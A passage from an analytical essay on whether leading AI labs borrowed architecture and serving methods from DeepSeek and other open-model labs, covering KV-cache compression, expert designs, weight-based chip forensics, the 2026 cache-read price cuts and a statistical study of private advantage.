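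### What Gemma 4 shows about Google

Google's Gemma 4 models, from April 2026, keep most of the Gemma 3 design. In the full-attention layers of the larger models, Google also reuses each key as the value. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that this shrinks those layers' cache by 37.5%. The model encodes position by rotating only a quarter of each key. If it stores the unrotated vector and a rotated copy of that quarter, it needs 1.25 vectors instead of two, which would match the reported reduction.

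DeepSeek's V4 also uses each cached vector as both key and value and rotates only part of it. But V4 came out in the same month as Gemma 4, so Google could not have learned this from the V4 report. Google could have got the idea from MLA, which derives keys and values from one stored vector, though Gemma 4 has no equivalent of MLA's compression step.

Google's report doesn't credit DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence that Google took nothing from it, because researchers often cite work related to a method whether or not they learned the method from it. For the reuse of keys, Google cites a paper from June 2026, two months after it released the models. Gemma 4's two smallest versions also share cached keys and values between layers. Google credits this to its own 2019 paper on multi-query attention, while Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, points to a 2024 paper by Brandon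 and colleagues that describes sharing between layers directly.

Gemma 4's closest match to a follower's design is in its 26-billion-parameter version, the only one with a mixture of experts. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 128 experts with an inner width of 704, of which the router picks eight, and a shared expert three times as wide. DeepSeek had popularised this combination of many small experts and a shared one since early 2024. But Microsoft researchers had used a shared expert in 2022, and Google cites only a 1991 paper for mixing experts. Google's report does not explain how training balances the load between experts, which would be stronger evidence about a link. Google's researchers knew the followers' work, because they compare Gemma 4 with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba, but it is unclear whether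 they borrowed the expert design.

### Copying among followers

The evidence that followers adopt each other's research is much clearer. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3, with more experts and fewer attention heads. The French company Mistral used the same architecture for Mistral Large 3, a year after DeepSeek published it. Mistral did not publish a technical report, but the configuration released with the weights leaves little doubt. The only change Raschka found in the language model was that it has half as many experts, each of them larger. The model uses Mistral's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so Mistral probably trained it from scratch.

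Zhipu used GQA in GLM-4.5, then switched to MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, crediting DeepSeek for both. It then improved on them. *LongStraw* (2026) describes the configuration of GLM-5.2, in which an indexer chooses up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. Only 21 of the 78 layers run the indexer. The other 57 reuse a nearby layer's choice, which saves the computation for scoring tokens and the memory for the indexer's keys. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released about three months after GLM-5.2, also reuses choices between layers. DeepSeek may have found this itself or learned it from others, since another research group had described a similar mechanism in 2026.

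American companies have also borrowed from DeepSeek. Reflection AI writes that Beam's expert layers largely follow DeepSeek's, including the small adjustments that steer tokens away from overloaded experts. Reflection found that adjustments of a constant size could make routing unstable late in training, so it gradually reduced them to zero. By the end of pretraining, the busiest expert handled only 4% more tokens than an equal share. Nvidia also uses DeepSeek's balancing method in Nemotron 3, whose attention design is quite different. Most of its layers are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a growing cache.

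Llama 4 shows that Meta adopted mixtures of experts, but not that it adopted DeepSeek's version. The timing suggests DeepSeek's influence, because Meta released Llama 4, the first Llama with a mixture of experts, four months after the V3 report. But Llama 4 Maverick sends each token through two experts with an inner width of 8,192, whereas V3 uses nine with a width of 2,048. Meta also kept GQA and put experts in only every second layer. These are older design choices that DeepSeek had moved away from.

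### Techniques that labs tried and dropped

Followers also publish techniques that others test and reject, and sometimes reverse their own choices. MiniMax built its M1 model, released in June 2025, around linear attention, in which most layers keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the conversation. Four months later, MiniMax returned to full attention for M2. According to Raschka, the company said linear attention had worked on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

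Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion that same month. Its 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear used MLA in every fourth layer and linear attention in the rest. For the linear layers, Moonshot refined Gated DeltaNet, a published method that Alibaba had just used in Qwen3-Next. In Alibaba's version, each head forgets old information at a single rate, while Moonshot gave every dimension its own rate. Moonshot then used the design in its flagship, Kimi K3, which is 58 times as large and has 69 linear layers and 24 MLA layers in the same pattern, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). MiniMax's failure therefore does not rule out linear attention for large models, and may have shown only that MiniMax's version was unsuitable.

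Zhipu ran a more systematic comparison before choosing DeepSeek's sparse attention. It took a 9-billion-parameter model with full attention, replaced half the layers with cheaper ones, and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. *GLM-5* gives the scores on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, at 128,000 tokens:

| Version | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 75.28 |
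| Sliding windows in alternate layers | 44.93 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.59 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.00 |
| Zhipu's simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.03 |

Alternating windows can work well in other models. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 uses windows in five of every six layers and scores 96.4 on RULER at the same length, although the models differ in size and training, so the scores are not directly comparable. The results probably differ because Google trained its model with windows from the start, while Zhipu removed long-range attention from a finished model that depended on it. A published negative result can therefore mislead a lab whose situation is different.

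Alibaba was less systematic about the shared expert. It used one in Qwen2.5, dropped it in Qwen3 and brought it back in Qwen3-Next. When Raschka wondered why Qwen3 lacked one, Junyang Lin, one of its developers, replied that the team had not seen a large enough improvement and worried about slower inference, adding "No straight answer to this question honestly." Reflection also left the shared expert out of Beam. After nearly three years of public models, the labs still disagree on whether this part of DeepSeek's design helps.

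### Learning, imitation or common hardware

Labs can arrive at similar designs because they learn from each other's results, copy a successful model without testing each part, or use the same chips and so face the same constraints. Hardware explains much of the similarity, since every lab that serves long conversations has to reduce how much memory the chip reads for each token. But labs have done this with grouped heads, sliding windows, compressed vectors and linear attention, so the hardware constraint alone does not determine which design a lab uses.

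Matching details are stronger evidence of adoption when they are arbitrary than when hardware dictates them. GLM-5 uses the same 512-number latent vector and 64-number positional key as DeepSeek, and no chip requires those sizes. Zhipu must have started from DeepSeek's design, and it says it did. It also learned from the design, because when MLA did worse than GQA in early tests, Zhipu found out where and why it failed and fixed it. Mistral may have run similar tests, but it has published no report of them, so its nearly identical design looks more like imitation.

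*The Foundation Nobody Owns*, an essay by the blogger fafi25, argues that the rejections prove the field is testing DeepSeek's ideas instead of copying them. This argument is convincing for MiniMax and Zhipu, which gave reasons, but less convincing for Alibaba, whose developer could not fully explain the change. The essay also presents the Indian company Sarvam as arriving at DeepSeek's expert design independently, yet says that Sarvam adopted the same playbook. Sarvam released its models in 2026, long after DeepSeek's papers, so their design is not evidence of independent discovery.

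The same test is mostly negative for the leaders. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss both keep their caches small with sliding-window attention and grouped-query attention, which OpenAI and Google had already used or published. The main exception is Gemma's use of small experts, but that design has no detail as specific as MLA's dimensions to show where it came from.

### Shared serving code

Code could spread a method faster than a paper, because a lab can run the code without rebuilding the method. In February 2025, DeepSeek released several internal components, including FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP, which handles communication between experts. That April, it decided against releasing its whole inference engine, the software that serves its models to users. The engine was an early fork of vLLM, an open-source project that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepSeek had tied it closely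 to its own cluster.

DeepSeek released a full inference engine, DeepInfer, on October 20, 2026. *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that the engine runs only V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. To generate text faster, a small draft model proposes five tokens at a time, and the main model checks them together. Another component predicts which tokens the main model will accept, so that unlikely ones can be skipped. This cuts the number of tokens checked by about 30%, but DeepSeek estimates that it raises total output by only 4% to 7% under its normal load.

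DeepSeek did not release its code for managing the cache and balancing load between machines, although it explained both in a blog post. These may be the most valuable parts for a leader, since DeepSeek says one of its clusters serves 155 trillion tokens a day. A leader could still use the rest of the code. DeepSeek had also released the software it uses to train draft models in June 2026, and fafi25 notes that DeepSeek demonstrated it on Google's Gemma and Qwen.

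OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not said that they use any of this code in their services. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss mentions Triton, OpenAI's language for programming chips, and FlashAttention, which came from university researchers. But the leading labs might use DeepSeek's code widely without leaving public evidence, because companies usually don't have to disclose the open-source software they run on their own servers, and engineers can read the code for ideas without running it.

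### Building on another lab's weights

Some American companies build directly on the followers' models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have launched products based on Chinese open models. Cursor, for example, built the Composer 2 model for its coding tool on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Such a company benefits from all the methods in the model without reproducing them. But most of these companies build applications, and a frontier leader would gain little by starting from a weaker model.

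The closest known case at a large lab is Meta. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, along with Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, to help train a model code-named Avocado. If the report is right, Meta was distilling from other labs' models, which can transfer skills without requiring Meta to adopt those labs' architectures or training methods. Meta was also trying to catch up, so this is again one follower learning from others.

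Public documents may undercount such uses. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched scientific papers and US patents for the names of language models. Researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in papers, with only a modest preference for American ones. US patents frequently mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that legal and political caution keeps the names of Chinese models out of patents, and that American companies use these models more than the patents indicate.

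Publication delay probably explains part of the difference. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most of those public by mid-2026 were filed before 2025, while DeepSeek was still much less well known. Even so, the contrast with scientific papers shows that the answer depends heavily on the kind of document one searches. Mentioning a model also doesn't show that researchers adopted its methods, since they often name models only because they tested them.

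### What the weights reveal

A model's weights can reveal facts that its lab didn't publish. Will DePue used weights to identify the chips used for several Chinese models in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026). Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original numbers. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for the ones that best reproduced these traces.

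With that many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should reach about eight sigma, or eight standard deviations above the average. The strongest evidence for each of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma and pointed to Blackwell chips, which the US restricts from export to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware. However, it identifies only the chips that generated the starting numbers, and a lab could in principle have trained the model on different chips. DePue ruled out specially configured AMD chips for one of the six models and considers them very unlikely for the rest.

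Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have trained K3 further instead of starting again. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro without a technical report, and the shared seed narrows down where its improvement could have come from. Comparing seeds could also show whether a company secretly built its open model on another lab's weights. Several followers probably now train on the same generation of chips as the leaders, so software they publish for those chips, such as DeepInfer, would need less adaptation at a leading lab than DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800 did.

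Forensics of this kind requires the weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to Claude, Gemini or the main GPT models.

### Open models and closed flagships

The evidence from gpt-oss and Gemma 4 applies to the leaders' best models only if each lab builds its open and closed models in similar ways, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Raschka thinks gpt-oss is probably a custom design for the open-source community, not a copy of GPT-4. OpenAI made the larger version fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one run with 16 gigabytes, and Google designed Gemma 4 for a range of hardware, including phones. GQA helps here because nearly all software supports it. Flagship models run in data centres and serve many users with very long conversations, so heavier compression like DeepSeek's is worth more there.

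Secrecy could also make a lab's open models differ from its private ones, because releasing weights reveals their architecture and gives the lab a reason to leave out its private methods. Secrecy does not explain why gpt-oss lacks MLA, which was already public and would have revealed only that OpenAI used it. The open models are therefore somewhat better evidence about borrowed methods than about private ones. However, OpenAI published gpt-oss eight months before DeepSeek described V4, so it cannot show whether OpenAI has since adopted any of V4's stronger compression.

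Grok 2.5 is a rare exception to the doubt about custom designs because it was a real production model. Elon Musk's company xAI used it as its flagship in 2024 and released its weights the following year. Its eight large experts were already an old-fashioned choice by then, according to Raschka, although it also has what amounts to a shared expert. But xAI built it before DeepSeek published V3, so its weights cannot show what a leading lab did after reading that report.

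## What closed labs' statements and prices reveal about adoption

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of the leaders' flagship models, but they can track prices and read what executives and staff have said about the followers' research. Most of these statements date from early 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sharply cut what they charge for rereading stored text, and at least one observer took the size of the cuts as proof that they had adopted DeepSeek's compressed attention.

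### What the leaders said about DeepSeek

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed statement in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He credited V3 with genuine engineering innovations, particularly in managing the KV cache and in pushing the mixture of experts further than before. He added that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 a month earlier, before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

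Amodei then predicted that US and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to much more expensive models, at least where US labs "haven't already discovered them". He also predicted that US companies would match V3's low cost, but said "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek", because their own costs were falling on the same trend. Both can be true if US labs take the few ideas they lack and get most of their savings from their own work. Neither prediction shows whether Anthropic already had a cache as small as DeepSeek's.

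The cost trend is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic already had the ideas in V3. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year. He put V3 about a factor of two behind year-old US models, so by his estimate it should have cost about an eighth as much to train as they did. That may explain why V3's total cost did not surprise him. But the trend combines separate discoveries, and Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly makes its own, most giving gains of about 1.2-fold and a very few giving tenfold. V3 could therefore have been on trend and still have contained an idea that Anthropic lacked.

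Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on chips, so he had a reason to present V3 as unremarkable. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* points out that Anthropic had no reasoning model at the time and may have wanted to play down R1. His praise for the cache work went against those interests, which makes it more credible. He also probably wouldn't have called the work "particularly innovative" if Anthropic had been using the same method for a year, although he may have been comparing it only with published research.

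Mark Zuckerberg was more direct about borrowing. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he told investors that Meta was still digesting several novel things DeepSeek had done, including "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems". He expected the rest of the field to learn something from every new company's launch, which is close to the shared-pool view. This view also suited him, since he was defending both Meta's open releases and a plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, mostly on infrastructure.

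Such a statement proves little about adoption. Llama 4 came out about two months later without DeepSeek's compressed attention or small experts. Meta probably couldn't have changed the design in time, because Zuckerberg said on the same call that the smallest Llama 4 model had finished pretraining. Meta may have used DeepSeek's ideas in later models, but those are closed, so outsiders can't check. Meta was also a follower, so even if it had kept its promise, the ideas would not have flowed back to a leader.

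OpenAI and Google mostly claimed that DeepSeek had found little they did not already know. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price and promised much better models, but did not mention any method. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in Paris in February 2025 that DeepSeek had used known techniques and made no new scientific advance. His statement does not rule out new engineering, which Amodei had praised. All three spoke days or weeks after investors had begun to doubt that the leaders' huge spending would give them a lasting advantage, and outsiders cannot disprove a company's claim that it made a discovery first in secret.

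### Had the leaders already found these methods?

OpenAI released o1 before DeepSeek released R1, so its priority on reasoning models is well documented. It is less clear whether other labs were also ahead of DeepSeek, or whether every finding in the R1 paper was already known. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, a reader asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately underemphasising it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic, too, had found that reinforcement learning greatly improves mathematics and coding, but his essay never mentions R1-Zero, which was trained without worked solutions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek in some cases implemented innovations US companies already knew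 and in others made real breakthroughs.

The best evidence that closed labs already had ways to shrink the KV cache when DeepSeek introduced MLA comes from Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google researchers. In June 2024, a month after MLA appeared, Character.AI explained in a blog post how it had made its cache more than 20 times smaller. It used multi-query attention and let only one layer in six read the whole conversation, while the others read the latest 1,024 tokens. It also shared caches between neighbouring layers, which saved another factor of two to three, and stored each cached number in eight bits.

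These savings multiply. In a 40-layer model with heads of 128 numbers, about 6.7 layers would read the whole conversation, and sharing would reduce their storage to that of 2.2 to 3.3 layers. Each of these needs 256 bytes per token, so the cache would grow by roughly 570 to 850 bytes per token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which also has 40 layers, needs 890 bytes. A closed American company was thus already serving customers in 2024 with a recipe that, at 40 layers, needs as little cache per token as DeepSeek's best design of 2026.

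Google probably had the recipe as well. Noam Shazeer, who invented multi-query attention at Google and later co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in August 2024. Google's larger Gemma 4 models use the same five-to-one pattern of layers as Character.AI, and the 26-billion-parameter version also has the same 1,024-token window. The hardware doesn't require those numbers, so this match suggests a link much more strongly than anything Gemma shares with DeepSeek. If Google did learn from Character.AI, the knowledge flowed back from a smaller company, though possibly through hiring rather than the post.

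An equally small cache may not work as well. Character.AI served casual conversations, where a model can forget details without much harm, but a coding agent has to find one line in hundreds of thousands of tokens. Multi-query attention also did worst in Liu and colleagues' controlled tests. So the leaders may have had a very small cache by 2024 but still lacked one that worked for the long tasks they now sell models for.

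There is no good public evidence of what compression the leaders had before they cut their prices. Some commentators assume they had none, and VentureBeat reports that models like GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 need more than 180 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 5.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it gives no source for the first figure, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the dimensions needed to calculate it. The article also misdescribes MLA as a way of keeping keys on the chip and moving values to cheaper memory.

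### Why agents pay mostly for cached text

An agent works through a task in steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test. Each step is a separate request, in which the software resends the earlier instructions, results and replies. To avoid reprocessing this text, the provider stores the text's KV cache and reloads it. The customer pays the full input price for new text, sometimes with a surcharge for storing it, and a much lower cache-read price for the rest.

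Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of its 100 steps adds 1,500 tokens of results and 500 tokens that the model writes. By the end, the conversation is about 220,000 tokens long, but the provider's repeated rereading of earlier parts adds up to 11.7 million tokens of cache reads. Opus 5 cost $0.50 per million tokens for cache reads, $6.25 for adding text to the cache and $25 for output. The reads would cost $5.84, the additions $1.36 and the output $1.25. Cache reads make up 98% of the tokens and 69% of the bill.

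The cost grows faster than the number of steps because later steps reread more. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson calculated that in a similar case, 20 turns with Opus 5 cost $2.32 and 100 turns cost $21.34, about nine times as much.

Some claims about the 2026 price cuts conflict because a share of tokens is not the same as a share of spending. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96–99% of "token expenditure" when agents write code. He infers that Fable 5.1, whose cache reads cost 75% less than Fable 5's, is 70–75% cheaper to use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates a saving of only 25% for typical workloads, and iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives up to 45% for agents. Since the other prices stayed the same, a 25% saving means that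 cache reads made up a third of the old bill, and a 45% saving means they made up 60%. Woolf's 96–99% is therefore too high as a share of spending, though realistic as a share of tokens.

### The cuts of July to September 2026

The table shows three cases in which one model replaced another, and one price cut to a model already on sale. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. Most of the figures come from Woolf's timeline. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists the same starting prices for Anthropic's models.

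| Change | Date of new price | Input | Output | Cache reads | Cache reads as a share of input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, same model | July 30 | 1 → 0.20 | 6 → 1.20 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 10% → 10% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 10 → 10 | 50 → 50 | 1 → 0.25 | 10% → 2.5% |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 5 → 4 | 25 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 10% → 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 5 → 2 | 30 → 10 | 0.50 → 0.10 | 10% → 5% |

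Sol's price for cached input fell in three steps. A table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, shows a temporary cut to $0.40 in August. GPT-6 Sol followed at $0.20 on September 22, and GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.10 a week later.

*The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous post on insufferable.dev, makes the bluntest case for adoption. It accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of copying DeepSeek's cache compression without acknowledgement, and says of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol that "the cache read costs are the proof of the adoption." Its only other evidence is what it regards as unusually quiet releases.

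The accusation has a reasonable basis. Most ways of making a model cheaper to run, such as using fewer parameters or faster chips, should reduce all its prices, whereas a smaller cache mainly reduces the cost of storing, moving and rereading earlier text. Cache reads became much cheaper relative to input in three of the four cases, and Fable 5.1 stands out because nothing else in its main price list changed. Its cache reads now cost 2.5% of the input price, close to the 2% for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which launched at $0.14 for input and $0.0028 for cache reads.

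OpenAI reduced the price of Luna's cache reads by 80%, as large a cut as Sol's, but it reduced Luna's input and output prices by the same percentage and did not replace the model. A large fall in the cache-read price could therefore be a sign of a new attention design only if that price also falls relative to the others.

### Timing and the size of the old margin

The release dates rule out part of the blogger's accusation, that the leaders copied the 437-fold reduction DeepSeek reached with V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, and Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on sale on the first day of that month. For their later models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had only a few weeks, which is too little time to train a model to store its cache in a new way and test it.

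DeepSeek's earlier methods, MLA (described in 2024) and sparse attention (2025), fit the dates better than V4, which it described in April 2026. Zhipu had added sparse attention to an existing model with little extra training, so a leader could have done the same for a summer release. This would not have shrunk the cache, but it would have reduced the computation done on it, which could also justify a lower price.

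However, the old cache-read prices look more like a convention than a measure of cost. Willison quotes OpenAI describing its price for cached text as a 90% discount, and the discount was the same for all three sizes of GPT-5.6. Anthropic also charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Six models of such different sizes are very unlikely to all have costs in exactly that proportion. When the companies dropped the convention, they may have been giving up profit.

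A rough calculation suggests the provider had profit to give up. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses none of DeepSeek's compression, needs about 52 gigabytes to cache 100,000 tokens, or 65% of an 80-gigabyte chip. If an agent's step lasts ten seconds and the chip rents for $2 an hour, that share of the chip costs about a third of a cent. At Opus 5's price, the customer would pay five cents to read those tokens from the cache. The estimate leaves out the cost of moving the cache, keeping it between steps and doing the attention arithmetic, and a leader's model may be larger. But even if the true cost were three times as high, the provider could cut the price by 75% and still cover it.

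The leaders' prices also remain far above DeepSeek's. VentureBeat reports that cache reads on V4-Pro cost $0.003625 per million tokens. They cost 28 times as much on GPT-6.1 Sol and 55 times as much on Opus 5.5. The leaders may be able to charge more because their models are better, so the higher prices aren't evidence that their caches are larger. Gaps this wide show how loosely price follows cost, which weakens any inference from price to architecture.

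### Competition

Competition from cheap followers could have forced the price cuts even if the leaders learned nothing from those followers. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* describes July 2026 as the start of a full-scale price war, with cheaper or more efficient models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios called Anthropic the clearest holdout, and Anthropic then made its two cuts in September.

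The details of OpenAI's price cuts suggest that it was responding to competition. It cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after the model's full launch, cut the mid-sized Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged that day. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Altman has also said that OpenAI expects so much use of its models that it doesn't need very high profit margins.

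The order of September's price changes points the same way. On September 22, Anthropic lowered the price of Opus 5.5's cache reads to 5% of the input price. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol the same day with cache reads still at 10%. A week later it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which halved the cache-read price but kept the same input and output prices. The two Sol models could have different attention designs, but OpenAI more likely matched Anthropic's discount. GPT-6 Astra, the larger model OpenAI had released that month, launched with cache reads at 10%. If OpenAI had compressed the cache for the whole GPT-6 family, Astra's customers would probably have received the discount too.

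A competitor can match a price without copying the method behind it. According to VentureBeat, Xiaomi matched DeepSeek's prices exactly for its new MiMo model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from a few months earlier, kept its cache small with sliding windows rather than DeepSeek's compression.

### Cheaper serving without new attention

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives a technical explanation for the July price cuts. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol itself to make the models cheaper to run. It rewrote much of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which together with related work reduced serving costs by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its draft model, the same kind of helper that DeepSeek uses in DeepInfer, and made generating text more than 15% more efficient. The engineers saved a large but unspecified amount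 by distributing requests better across machines, and they tuned how they manage the KV cache for different kinds of request. They do not mention DeepSeek or any change to the attention design.

If the first two gains are independent and apply to the whole cost, together they reduce it by about 30%. For Luna's costs to fall by 80%, the other improvements would have had to cut the remaining cost by a factor of about 3.5. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company was passing its efficiency gains on to customers, but the disclosed figures account for only part of the 80% cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports the same explanation and adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

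Caching software improved too. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) announced that the system would find reusable text more often, which saves the provider from processing that text again even if the stored cache is as large as before.

Anthropic has explained less. According to Woolf, it attributed Opus 5.5's prices to the model needing less compute to serve than Opus 5, which could mean a smaller model, faster software or sparse attention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the total saving on typical workloads at 40%. Cheaper tokens account for only part of that, because the model also uses fewer tokens per task, as Vonk (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5*. In the 100-step agent example, the new prices alone would cut the bill from $8.45 to $4.43, mostly through cheaper cache reads.

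A smaller model is a poor explanation for Fable 5.1's price cut, because it should have lowered the input and output prices as well. It better explains the cut for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose input price fell by 60% and output price by two thirds. New chips could also have contributed. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in June that OpenAI had designed an inference chip with Broadcom that would lower costs by about half. OpenAI did not credit that chip with any of the savings in its July account.

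The general decline in costs, whatever its causes, could account for some of the price cuts. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half in a little over three months. At that rate, costs would have fallen by about a third in the 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which is close to Anthropic's 40% cut. They would have halved in the 95 days between the announcements of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the price fell somewhat faster than that. Both new models are also better than their predecessors, so the cost of a fixed level of ability must have fallen further than the prices did.

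The trend makes the price cuts less surprising, but unlike a price war, it is not an alternative explanation to adoption. Labs lower costs 13-fold a year partly through technical methods, and DeepSeek's papers may be one source of those methods.

### OpenAI's secret saving

One report does connect a leader's lower costs to the KV cache. *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026), published in the trade publication Digitimes, relayed a claim that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to halve the cost of running its models. *推理成本砍掉一半以上，OpenAI摸着DeepSeek过河* (Zimubang, 2026), a Chinese commentary, cites unnamed insiders who said that the saving came mainly from the cache. Its title plays on the Chinese saying about crossing a river by feeling for the stones, with DeepSeek in place of the stones, and the article compares the new method to MLA.

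Zimubang drew the comparison itself, and OpenAI had not published the method. The article also repeats a claim that a few hundred chips could now do the work of tens of thousands, which contradicts a halving of costs. It quotes the technology commentator Andrew Curran, who attributed the advance to a new architecture from a team that had split off from OpenAI. If Curran was right, the idea came from OpenAI's researchers or their former colleagues.

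OpenAI's secrecy is more informative than the comparison. Long's *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密* summarises a report by The Information, an American technology publication, whose reporter said that the engineers did not want to tell even other OpenAI employees how the method worked, because rival labs might quickly adopt it if it leaked. Such precautions would make little sense if OpenAI had just installed a design that anyone could download from DeepSeek. The engineers evidently believed they had something their rivals lacked, though it could still have been an improvement on a published idea, as Zhipu's version of sparse attention was.

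If the report is accurate, OpenAI's July account of its savings may have left out the most important one, and we could infer little from its not mentioning attention. The episode would then support the ladder of private leads more than the shared pool, though perhaps only for a while, since the engineers also expected a leaked method to spread quickly.

### What disclosure would settle the question

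The most useful number would be the cache size per token for two successive models, such as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If it had not changed, better compression could not explain the price cut. If it had shrunk severalfold, outsiders would know that Anthropic had changed its design, but they still would not know whose idea it had used.

Outsiders would need to know the structure of a closed model's attention step to identify where the design came from. A general description, such as "efficient attention", would not be enough. MLA's distinctive vector sizes would point to DeepSeek, as they did in Zhipu's model, and so would a lightning indexer or V4's way of merging tokens. Heads that share keys, combined with 1,024-token windows, would point to Google or Character.AI.

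Even a full description would not show whether the lab had the method before a follower published it. Only dated internal records could show that, such as experiment logs and code from before May 2024 for MLA or before April 2026 for V4's compression. The leaders could let an auditor read these records without publishing them. A lab that had the method first would gain some credit but would also reveal what it had kept secret, and a lab that had borrowed the method would have no reason to agree. Admitting that it borrowed would be especially awkward for Anthropic, which has publicly accused Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs.

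Customers could learn a little on their own by measuring how fast a model generates text as a conversation grows. Generation slows steadily with full attention, and much less with sparse attention or strong compression. But providers can hide the difference by assigning more chips to long conversations, and sliding-window attention would also limit the slowdown. Such a test could show that a leader had made long conversations cheap to serve, but not whether it used DeepSeek's method or one it developed itself.

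## Statistical studies of shared progress, private advantage and lag

Outsiders cannot see which methods the leaders use, but they can compare how well models perform with how much computing power went into training them. If all labs learned to get better performance from the same computing power at about the same time, they were probably using shared methods. A company that consistently got better performance than others from the same computing power probably had a private advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated the size of both effects for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

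### Separating scale from methods

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, used scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C* + *p* + *d* + *e*

Here *y* is a model's score as a fraction, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side, called the log-odds, turns a score of 50% into 0, 73% into 1 and 88% into 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. The terms on the right divide up the possible reasons for a high score:

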